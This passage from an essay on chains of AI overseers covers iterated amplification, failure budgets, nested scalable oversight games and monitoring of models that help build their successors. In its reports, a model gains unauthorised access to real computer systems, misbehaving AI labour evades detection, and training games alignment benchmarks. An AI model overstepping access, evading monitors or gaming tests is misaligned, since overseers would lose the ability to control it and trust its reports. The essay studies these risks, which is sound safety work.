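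Defenders of the basin argument reply that any goal can drift during learning, and that more intelligent systems should be better at keeping their goals stable. This is reasonable, but a system might become capable of serious harm before it can keep its goals stable. The argument also combines two claims that need separate evidence. A fully corrigible system may well protect its corrigibility, but that doesn't establish that a partly corrigible one will fill in what is missing.

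Another criticism is that the image of a basin makes trial and error seem more dependable than it is. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake can find and fix leaks, but needs a theory of storms and rust to predict what an ocean storm will do to bolts after ten years of rust. AI developers can likewise correct the faults they see while a system has little freedom. But they have no comparable theory of how its goals will respond to the very different situation it will be in after it has run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training away each visible fault may remove only the evidence of a deeper one. A helpful system can't easily supply such a theory, because it also has to guess how it will change.

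Critics of the ship comparison point out that change can be gradual. A system might notice the first signs of change as its situation shifts, and report them while it still wants to help. People who lose a religious faith often have doubts for years before they leave. But someone who realises that a habit works against their aims may stop endorsing it immediately, leaving no time to report the change. Both probably happen, so early reports would catch only the slower changes.

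### Whether people need a basin too

Suppose corrigibility works perfectly, and every system adopts its overseer's values. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai observes that the overseer may hold a distorted version of the values they would accept on reflection. They may give too much weight to a current ideology. More worryingly, they may have habits that stop them from discovering the distortion, such as avoiding arguments against their moral beliefs or preferring advisers who agree with them. A corrigible system would help such an overseer get what they want, including advisers who share their views.

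The combination of person and system ends up with good values only if human values themselves have a basin of attraction. If they do, a system that starts with a rough guess at human values and improves it by reflection might reach them too, which would weaken Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility. One reply is that a corrigible system at least avoids making its first guess permanent. Dai doubted this, because overseers with bad habits of thought could make their own mistakes permanent. By contrast, developers might be able to inspect what a value-learning system had learned and notice the problem.

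Others argue that Dai's worry overlooks how every system in a corrigible chain refers back to the same people, whereas each system in an ordinary chain copies its predecessor. Corrigible systems are like photocopies of one original rather than photocopies of photocopies, so a flaw in the original appears in every copy but doesn't grow. If the people also have deeper values that conflict with their stated ones, a capable system that studies them carefully might work out the deeper values.

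This reply is right about one source of drift, but it assumes that the original stays the same. Taking advice from a series of AI systems may change how people think. And in iterated amplification, earlier systems answer the subquestions, not those people.

### Telling drift from moral learning

Some changes in values are improvements, such as starting to consider passengers who can't use stairs, whom the first planner overlooked. Preventing the overseer's values from being lost to drift can therefore worsen the problem Dai worries about, because it can also preserve the overseer's mistakes.

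People who worry mainly about drift compare a later system with the original overseer and count departures as errors. This comparison is easy to make, but it preserves the overseer's mistakes. People who hope for moral learning instead compare the system with what the overseer would accept after learning more and thinking longer. This allows improvement, but nobody can observe conclusions the overseer hasn't reached, so a persuasive system could present almost any change as progress.

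Asking people to approve each step doesn't settle the matter, because every step might seem reasonable to the people alive at the time and still lead somewhere the first generation would rightly have rejected. A commenter on Dai's essay suggests giving a somewhat more capable judge the facts and memories of both generations and seeing whether it reliably sides with one of them. This could work when later people know more. For people who have damaged themselves, for example by becoming addicted to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, the commenter suggests asking whether they could still survive without their technology. That test would catch extreme damage, but it wouldn't help decide how much to spend on lifts.

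Developers can at least test whether reasons caused a change in values. If a chain came to favour accessible designs because of evidence about disabled passengers, a second chain without that evidence should change less. If both change equally, something other than the evidence is responsible, and the new value deserves suspicion even if it sounds admirable. A change caused by a bad argument would also pass this test, so people would still have to judge the reasons.

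### How assistance biases human judgement

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge answers from a model that knows more than they do. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

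The participants answered correctly about 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have done better by accepting the model's original answers, which were right 75% of the time. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Participants rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers. In 20 of those cases, the model had itself changed to the right answer during the conversation. But participants also failed to accept roughly 100 of its 576 right answers, so the error rate rose from 25% to 29%. If a chain repeated this step at the same rates, its error rate would settle at about 32%, even though its growth factor would be about 0.45, well below one.

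Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly different from the other half's 69%. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the later group, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any evidence for part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

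Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, which resembles letting the system choose the subquestions in amplification. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. However, that group was small, and the researchers recruited it separately.

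Bowman and co-authors reported in 2022 that people working with a model outperformed either people or models alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less accurate. Some of the original gain may have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

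These models are old, and the questions had definite answers. Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers couldn't calculate an error rate this way, and nothing would warn an overseer that its rising confidence was unwarranted.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers could compare the system's judgements with those of the original people at regular intervals. To limit bias, those people should record their judgements before they see the system's. They would have to do this without the system's help, which rules out many later questions that they could not judge alone.

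The larger problem is time. A person who makes one careful judgement every five minutes makes about 24,000 in a working year. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, estimates that checking every plan a useful AI system considers would probably take billions or trillions of judgements. One billion would take about 42,000 person-years, so developers would need a model trained to predict what the people would say. Byrnes compares this model to the imagined opinion of an admired friend, which can keep someone honest when the friend is absent. But the model's predictions may gradually drift from the people's actual judgements, so developers would still need to compare the two on a random sample.

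People also become careless. According to Respira's *The approve button is gone. What replaces it* (2026), human reviewers in an Anthropic experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and only 5% after fifty approval prompts. Approving commands differs from judging values, but short sessions and planted errors would be sensible precautions in both. If years of AI advice have changed the original people, they are no longer a fixed reference. Developers could keep some of them away from the systems, but those people would miss the evidence and discussion that legitimate moral learning needs.

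Unlike people, stored copies of earlier systems don't change over time. Keeping them for comparison is easy, but examining their disagreements with later systems takes a lot of human time. If two systems differ on 2% of a 10,000-question test and a person needs half an hour to examine each case, every comparison takes 100 hours. The earlier system also keeps its mistakes, so some disagreements will come from real improvements in the later one, and it may be unable to handle the newest questions at all.

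A system could instead decline questions outside the overseer's competence, but it would first have to recognise them. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in tasks such as image classification, but less so for systems that act. For example, if 200 of 10,000 questions are beyond the overseer, a system whose detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would decline 180 questions correctly and 490 unnecessarily. It would still answer the remaining 20 that are beyond the overseer. Questions about values may be harder to detect than this example assumes, because "Is this fair?" uses the same familiar words whether it concerns bus fares or a machine that predicts people's movements.

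Declining also gives up some of the capability iterated amplification is supposed to provide. Byrnes gives the example of a system inventing new nanotechnology. Its plans would contain concepts its supervisor has never heard of, and if it may pursue only plans the supervisor already understands, it can't invent much. Developers could let it answer the technical questions and leave the choice between outcomes to people, but each choice would have to wait until someone had learned enough to make it.

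## Setting a failure budget for a chain of overseers

People often defend trusting a long chain of AI systems with a proof by induction: if the first system is safe, and every safe system can make a safe successor, then every system in the chain is safe. Some people who expect AI systems to start building their successors soon think the first condition is nearly met, because current models mostly try to do what users ask. Critics reply that a model may behave well only because it has few other options, and that a model with lasting memory may develop different goals after months of use. The second condition matters more, because after the first few rounds people contribute little, and a system's safety depends on how well its predecessor trained it.

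In a mathematical proof, the second condition has no exceptions. If each round instead has a small chance ε of producing an unsafe successor, the argument establishes only that system n is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 1%, this is 82% after 20 rounds and 37% after 100. The argument also gives no reason to expect the chain to recover once a system is unsafe, because it covers only the successors of safe systems. A later round may correct a wrong cost estimate, but an unsafe system may train its successors to hide the problem. Developers therefore need a budget mainly for failures that later rounds can't be relied on to correct.

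The argument needs the second condition to hold in every round, but the evidence for it comes from early rounds, when people can still check the results. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, lists as an open problem which safety properties can survive a long series of different updates. The chain may also branch. If every system makes two successors, ten rounds involve 2,046 handovers instead of ten. At a failure rate of 0.005% per handover, the chance of at least one failure rises from 0.05% to almost 10%.

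### Dividing up the allowed risk

Suppose developers accept a 0.1% chance that something goes irreversibly wrong during 20 rounds. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances for each round, so a limit of 0.005% per round is enough. This is true even if failures in different rounds have a common cause.

The limits can differ between rounds. If a trial costs 100 times as much in the last round as in the others, because people need far longer to judge each answer, the cheapest plan sets the last round's limit ten times as high as the others. But a failure in the last round involves the most capable system, which is a reason to set that limit lower.

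If the chain has no planned last round, the allowances must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as in Chazelle and Wang's theorem. One schedule that works is

allowance for round t = 6B / (π²t²)

where B is the total budget. The factor 6/π² makes the allowances add up to exactly B.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use such schedules for a system that keeps modifying itself. The system adopts a change only if a statistical test shows that the change improves a stated score. They prove that if each test's chance of wrongly accepting a change stays within that test's allowance, the chance of *ever* adopting a change that is not an improvement stays within the budget. A test uses up its allowance even when it rejects a change, because otherwise developers could keep proposing changes until a bad one passed by luck.

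### How many tests a limit requires

A system that fails in a fraction p of trials has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent trials without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, developers need about 3/p trials without a failure, which is enough to bring that probability below 5%. For a limit of 0.005%, they need about 60,000 failure-free trials. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need about 95,000 trials.

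The table compares equal limits over 20 rounds with the shrinking schedule, both for a total budget of 0.1%.

| Round | Equal limit | Trials needed | Shrinking limit | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 0.061% | 4,900 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 0.00061% | 490,000 |
| 20 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 0.00015% | 2 million |
| 100 | budget spent | – | 0.0000061% | 49 million |

Over the first 20 rounds, the equal limits need 1.2 million trials and the shrinking ones about 14 million, so deciding on the last round in advance greatly reduces testing.

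Even these figures are too low for a whole chain. A system slightly over the limit still has almost a 5% chance of passing its test, and over 20 tests such a mistake becomes likely. To be 95% confident about all 20 rounds, developers need 99.75% confidence in each, which takes about 120,000 trials per round.

A limit for a round is also stricter than the same limit for a decision. If a system makes 1,000 decisions before its successor replaces it, and each could cause irreversible harm, the limit per decision is 0.000005%, and supporting it takes 60 million trials. Testing one finished system also gives evidence only about that system. Wu and colleagues distinguish this from evidence about a training procedure, which has to come from repeated training runs. The induction argument requires evidence about the procedure, and nobody can afford 60,000 training runs.

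Current safety tests use far fewer prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A system that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, twice the limit used here, would have an 81% chance of passing that suite without a failure. Many prompts are also variations on the same template, so they add less evidence than independent ones. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 60,000 of them provide only as much evidence as about 32,000 independent prompts.

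A test that finds no failures is evidence only about inputs like those tested. When Kaur compared two widely used test suites with real user queries, the suites' prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. In iterated amplification, the questions also change from round to round, so a system could pass 60,000 questions about bus routes and still fail most questions about predicting passengers' behaviour.

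### Getting more from each test

Proof can reduce the number of trials needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs. If developers can prove that a program is correct on most inputs, they have to sample only the rest. If a proof covers 99.9% of expected inputs, a total failure limit of 0.005% allows a 5% failure rate on the remaining 0.1%, and 60 failure-free trials on those inputs are enough to support that rate. This could work for the software that routes questions between copies of a model, but not for judging a transit plan, because nobody has a formal definition of a good one.

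Searching for failures can help too. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe system and 10% of campaigns against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. To estimate the 90% figure, developers would have to run campaigns against a system known to be unsafe. The estimate is too high if the system being evaluated detects the test and behaves better than usual.

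Testers usually fix the failures they find, so they want to know how likely they are to meet a kind of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that updates an upper limit on this probability after every test. Developers can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough, and the guarantee still holds. An ordinary confidence limit would be misleading if they stopped when the results looked good. The method assumes that the test tasks match those the system will face or differ from them in a known way, but developers rarely know how the next round's questions will compare with the test tasks.

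### What strict limits cost

In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program adjusted its own numerical settings for 40 rounds. With only a brief screening test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. The full procedure prevented all such mistakes but took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test in each round also prevented them all, with slightly fewer evaluations, so the shrinking allowances added nothing there. In noisier simulations, the shrinking allowances reduced the share of runs with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but they also blocked some useful changes. Nearly all the mistakes they prevented were changes that made no difference. The guarantee applies to average scores, so it doesn't limit rare catastrophes.

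*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that an imperfect checker can reject nearly all useful changes. Suppose a checker gives every proposed successor a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe successors follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the checker may pass only 0.005% of unsafe successors, it must set the pass mark so high that it rejects 99.8% of safe ones. For it to pass half the safe ones under the same limit, the averages would have to be nearly four standard deviations apart.

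Scrivens proves that giving each round the same failure allowance yields the most improvements over a fixed number of rounds. If the allowance for round t is proportional to 1/t², the expected number of improvements stays finite however long the chain runs, so progress eventually stops. These results assume that safe and unsafe successors can look alike to the checker. A checker that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this limit on improvements. Scrivens tested such a checker on the small language model GPT-2, and it accepted an estimated 35% of changes. However, "safe" meant only that the model's ability to predict text had not become much worse, and the guarantee relied on an estimated constant.

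A looser goal is to limit the average rate of failures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has several overseers score each action a system proposes. The system becomes more cautious after every violation and less cautious after safe actions, which keeps the long-run violation rate at or below a chosen target. This suits failures that people can observe and repair. But a system can meet a target of one violation per 1,000 decisions and still commit an irreversible one, and a violation that nobody notices makes the system less cautious, just as a safe action would.

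### Overseers that oversee stronger overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how risk builds up when trusted systems oversee a stronger system, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, a measure from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

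P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating in the game, and S is the stronger system's. These ratings can differ from the systems' general ratings, which measure overall ability. In the model, as a system's general rating increases, its game rating stays flat until the system is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. The slope of that line is the number of points game rating rises for each point of general rating.

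The whole process succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so the model multiplies the chances together. If both slopes are one, n equal steps succeed with probability

(1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))^(−n)

Here g is the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, and d is the gap in their game ratings. If g is 400 and d is zero, the first overseer and the final system are equally good at the game, although the final system is much more capable overall. An overseer facing a system of the same general ability therefore has a 400-point advantage.

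| Steps | General gap per step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps make each game easier, but the overseer has to win more of them. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, its chance of winning a game can't rise above 91%, however small the steps are. Beyond a certain number of steps, the added risk of losing a game outweighs the benefit of easier games. If neither side has an advantage at equal general ability, extra steps only lower the overall chance of success. For example, with both gaps at 400 points, that chance is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

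The failure budget of 0.005% per round looks very hard to meet in this model, because an overseer would need an advantage of about 1,720 points in every game to lose that rarely.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues measured ratings by having language models play four games. They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

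| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system under control in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Debate and Wargames, extra capability helped overseers but barely helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often produced faults that worked. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability.

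These estimates are not forecasts for a real chain. The models' general ratings, taken from a public leaderboard based on human preferences, spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, which is old by current standards. The opponents worked against the overseer because a prompt told them to. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a fault that one overseer misses could help defeat the next. It assumes, too, that a system becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won a game against it, which restates the second condition of the induction argument.

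Engels and colleagues contrast their results with US safety limits of one in 100,000 per hour for aviation fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. These limits are rates over time, so the comparison depends on how often developers run a chain. A chain with a total risk of 0.1% would match the reactor limit if developers ran one every ten years. If they ran one every month and any failure were permanent, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 58 years. At Debate's estimated failure rate of 48.3%, the chance would fall to one half in just over a month.

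### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Researchers had already tried passing supervision through models of increasing size. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and co-authors found that GPT-4 outperformed its weaker teacher. They also measured how much each student recovered of the performance gap between its weak teacher and the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% with correct answers, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

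On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of a small gap but almost none of a very large one. Burns and co-authors therefore inserted two models of intermediate size, each trained on answers from the one before. This helped considerably, especially for the largest students. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A wider gap had not reduced the share recovered on those tasks, so smaller steps could help less.

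Later results were mixed too. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that an intermediate model improved the final student and made it less likely to deceive its weak supervisor, possibly because the intermediate model's knowledge covered cases that the weak model's did not. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), an intermediate model only partly protected the strong student's accuracy from the weak teacher's mistakes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reported larger alignment gains when teacher and student were closer in size, which supports small steps but doesn't test a chain of them.

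*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared whole chains with direct transfer in mathematics. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a half-billion-parameter expert, then passed its skill to larger models by having it score answers they wrote. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% when the expert taught it directly, and 76.8% at the end of a chain through three intermediate sizes. Every chain that used this method did worse than direct transfer, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones, though the differences were only a point or two.

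The first intermediate model scored 53.0%, compared with the expert's 39.8%, but its student did worse than one the expert taught directly. A developer who chose the next overseer by test score would therefore have picked the worse teacher.

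## Monitoring AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude also runs experiments and checks proposed code for bugs. People still choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

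In the same essay, from June 2026, the company considered a future in which models design and train their successors without humans. It warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could then compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control. It also thought that well-aligned models might solve problems people have not, but that people might be unable to tell which was happening.

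As in iterated amplification, people assisted by the current system produce what the next one learns from, so a mistake can pass between models through code, training data or a faulty test. But a company's next model also learns from human writing, ratings and rewards on many tasks, rather than only learning to reproduce an overseer's answers. This gives developers more chances to correct an inherited fault, but also more places to introduce a new one. Human reviewers are also struggling to keep up, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. It estimates that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

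### A model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

There are so many routes from one model to the next that nobody can calculate the growth factor from the training procedure alone. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model intended to estimate where the process leads. It divides the AI labour used to build AI into cooperative labour, which tends to make later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to make them harder to oversee and correct. It classifies labour by task, so an AI model that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks supplies both kinds.

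The main equation uses five quantities:

- q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, initially 5%.
- h is the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. It starts at 5 and shrinks as AI labour grows.
- k is leakage, the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. The central estimate is 6.2% for people and AI alike.
- r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central estimate is 1, meaning equally well.
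- f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed, initially 28%.

new uncooperative labour = (1 − f) × (k(1 − q + h) + rq)

At the start, leakage contributes 0.062 × 5.95, or about 0.37, and reproduction adds 0.05. Fixes remove 28% of the total, leaving about 0.30, which is roughly 5% of all new labour. The uncooperative share therefore starts out almost steady, as EleutherAI intended when it chose the leakage rate.

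The balance no longer holds as AI labour grows and h shrinks towards zero. Leakage from AI replaces leakage from people, but existing uncooperative labour is now a larger part of the workforce and reproduces itself. The growth factor in the earlier recursion is roughly (1 − f)r, or 0.72. If f stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%.

But f changes too:

f = fixed / (fixed + found but not fixed + hidden)

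These are running totals for kinds of misbehaviour. The hidden part grows because larger and more autonomous systems are harder to monitor and because uncooperative labour develops ways to evade detection. In the long run, f falls to about 19%, the growth factor rises to about 0.81, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, although it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

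If AI labour doubles every five months, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Nothing special happens when it overtakes, so a developer who checks the system only at a planned "handover" could miss the problem.

Any one of the changes in this table would keep the share below 10%.

| What changes | How much it must change |
|---|---|
| Accidental leakage from AI | Falls by about half |
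| Reproduction of uncooperative labour | Becomes about 30% less effective |
| Effort spent on monitoring | Rises about threefold |
| Speed of fixing known problems | Rises about sixfold |

Even extremely fast fixes leave the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't found. Reducing only the leakage from human work makes no difference in the long run, since AI eventually does nearly all the work.

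Several of the inputs are little more than guesses. EleutherAI took a 2.5% rate of observed misbehaviour from company monitoring and simulated tests, then doubled it on the assumption that monitors catch half, though its evidence on the catch rate ranges from 30% to 90%. It assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring, but has no strong reason to rule out ten times. It also assumes equal reproduction, but only as a starting point.

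The most doubtful choice is to treat all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, when most of it isn't. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. On the other hand, 35% of EleutherAI's simulated futures stay below the 10% line when the rates are constant, but only 20% to 29% do when leakage and reproduction fluctuate. The 25% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but developers can use the model to identify what they most need to measure.

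### Whether safety carries over between releases

Real model releases offer some evidence, although people did most of the work of developing them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models that accept both text and images, and later a successor to each, on the same 726 prompts. Professional testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers, half with text alone and half with an image. Annotators gave 82,256 ratings. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded, as a range across the two formats, and the overall change the paper reports.

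| Model family | Earlier model | Later model | Stated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o to 5) | 4–7% | 26–27% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 to 4.5) | Under 3% | 19–20% | +10% |
| Pixtral (12B to Large) | 63–72% | 50–60% | −7% |
| Qwen (VL Plus to Omni) | 32–36% | 34–35% | −5% |

The stated changes don't match the success rates. For example, GPT's rate rose by about 21 percentage points, and Qwen's hardly changed. In both sets of figures, GPT and Claude became easier to provoke and Pixtral became harder, so the directions of the changes are more trustworthy than their sizes.

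Part of the increase may come from a change in policy. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests outright, and a model that refuses almost everything rarely says anything harmful. The number of annotators also fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases. All prompts were in English, covered three kinds of harm and were limited to one exchange. The study can't identify the cause of the changes, but it shows that a newer model isn't necessarily safer on an old test.

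Other tests suggest the opposite. EleutherAI calculated that the misbehaviour scores Anthropic publishes with its models fall by half about every four months on any one version of the test. But the same model tends to score higher on a newer version. Developers probably fix the problems a test reveals while others remain. Stricter judging could also explain some of the rise, because Anthropic changed the judge model with each version.

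### What outside reviewers could confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is similar to the induction argument for a chain of overseers. Both arguments would be weaker if a model's abilities and inclinations changed suddenly with scale, which the report lists as a possibility.

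In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

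That doubt matters more for a chain of models than the low rating does. Suppose an assessment finds "low risk" 95% of the time when risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That finding then multiplies the odds that risk is low by only about 1.2. The reviewers' reassurance also depends on the model's limited capability, and each new model is meant to be more capable. The review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

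In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk, AI that automates research. It agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to show this. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

By November, METR had much more access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

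### Testing old models again

A monitor for a chain of models should test old models as well as new ones. Suppose developers release three models and write a new set of tests for each. This hypothetical table gives the share of tasks on which each set finds misbehaviour.

| | First tests | Second tests | Third tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Second model | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
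| Third model | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The third tests find more misbehaviour in the second model than in the first, although the first tests suggest rapid improvement and the results at each release (2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%) look almost level. The first model's figure has nearly stopped rising, so its true rate may be about 3%, in which case the first tests found two thirds of its misbehaviour. The figure might instead have stopped rising because the tests stopped improving.

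EleutherAI proposes compiling such a table from measurements to estimate how much misbehaviour developers miss. Developers would have to keep old models, old tests and realistic samples of the work those models did, including any web pages they used. The method's main weakness is delay, because the third model's 2.2% means little until developers have run later tests on that model. By then, it may have helped build a fourth and a fifth.

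Anthropic has already found a missed failure in old records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the search could have missed incidents that Claude fails to recognise.

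Developers also need to compare each release with a fixed early version, as in the text chains. If the rule is only that each release may be up to 10% worse than the one before, misbehaviour could rise to 2.6 times its original level over ten releases without any release breaking the rule. The comparison has to cover particular harms, which a general drift score such as SAHOO's can't identify.

Developers can find a problem in one model and still fail to fix it in the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models. A monitor should therefore record when developers found each problem, what they did about it and whether it returned in the next model.

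Developers need to confirm each fix with tests that they didn't use in training. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. Training of that kind would move misbehaviour from the found group to the hidden group in EleutherAI's equation, while the published score improved.

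### Agreeing what stops the next round

Measurements protect a chain only if some results would stop it. In EleutherAI's simulations, 60% of futures stay below the 10% line if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour overtakes human labour, compared with 29% if it is higher. A rising rate is therefore a reason to stop. But a steady rate doesn't prove that continuing is safe, because every good future has a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's.

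Developers could agree before each round to stop if any of these happened:

- A severe problem that they had marked as fixed returned.
- The new model did worse than the early reference on an important test, by more than a set margin.
- New tests found twice as much misbehaviour in the previous model as its release tests had.
- Monitors missed more than a set share of deliberately planted faults.

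The third rule would stop a chain whose latest model looked fine, because its tests had probably missed a lot too.

A stopping rule also has to cover uncertain measurements. Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. If a rule takes effect at a factor of two, developers should decide beforehand whether an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error triggers it.

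Companies may not want to commit in advance to pausing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic also argues that if one company pauses alone, another takes the lead. Some flexibility is reasonable because tests go out of date. But a company that can relax a rule after seeing the test result will be most tempted to do so when stopping is most expensive. An outside body could instead approve changes to the rules and decide when work may resume.

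### Whether to delegate alignment work to AI

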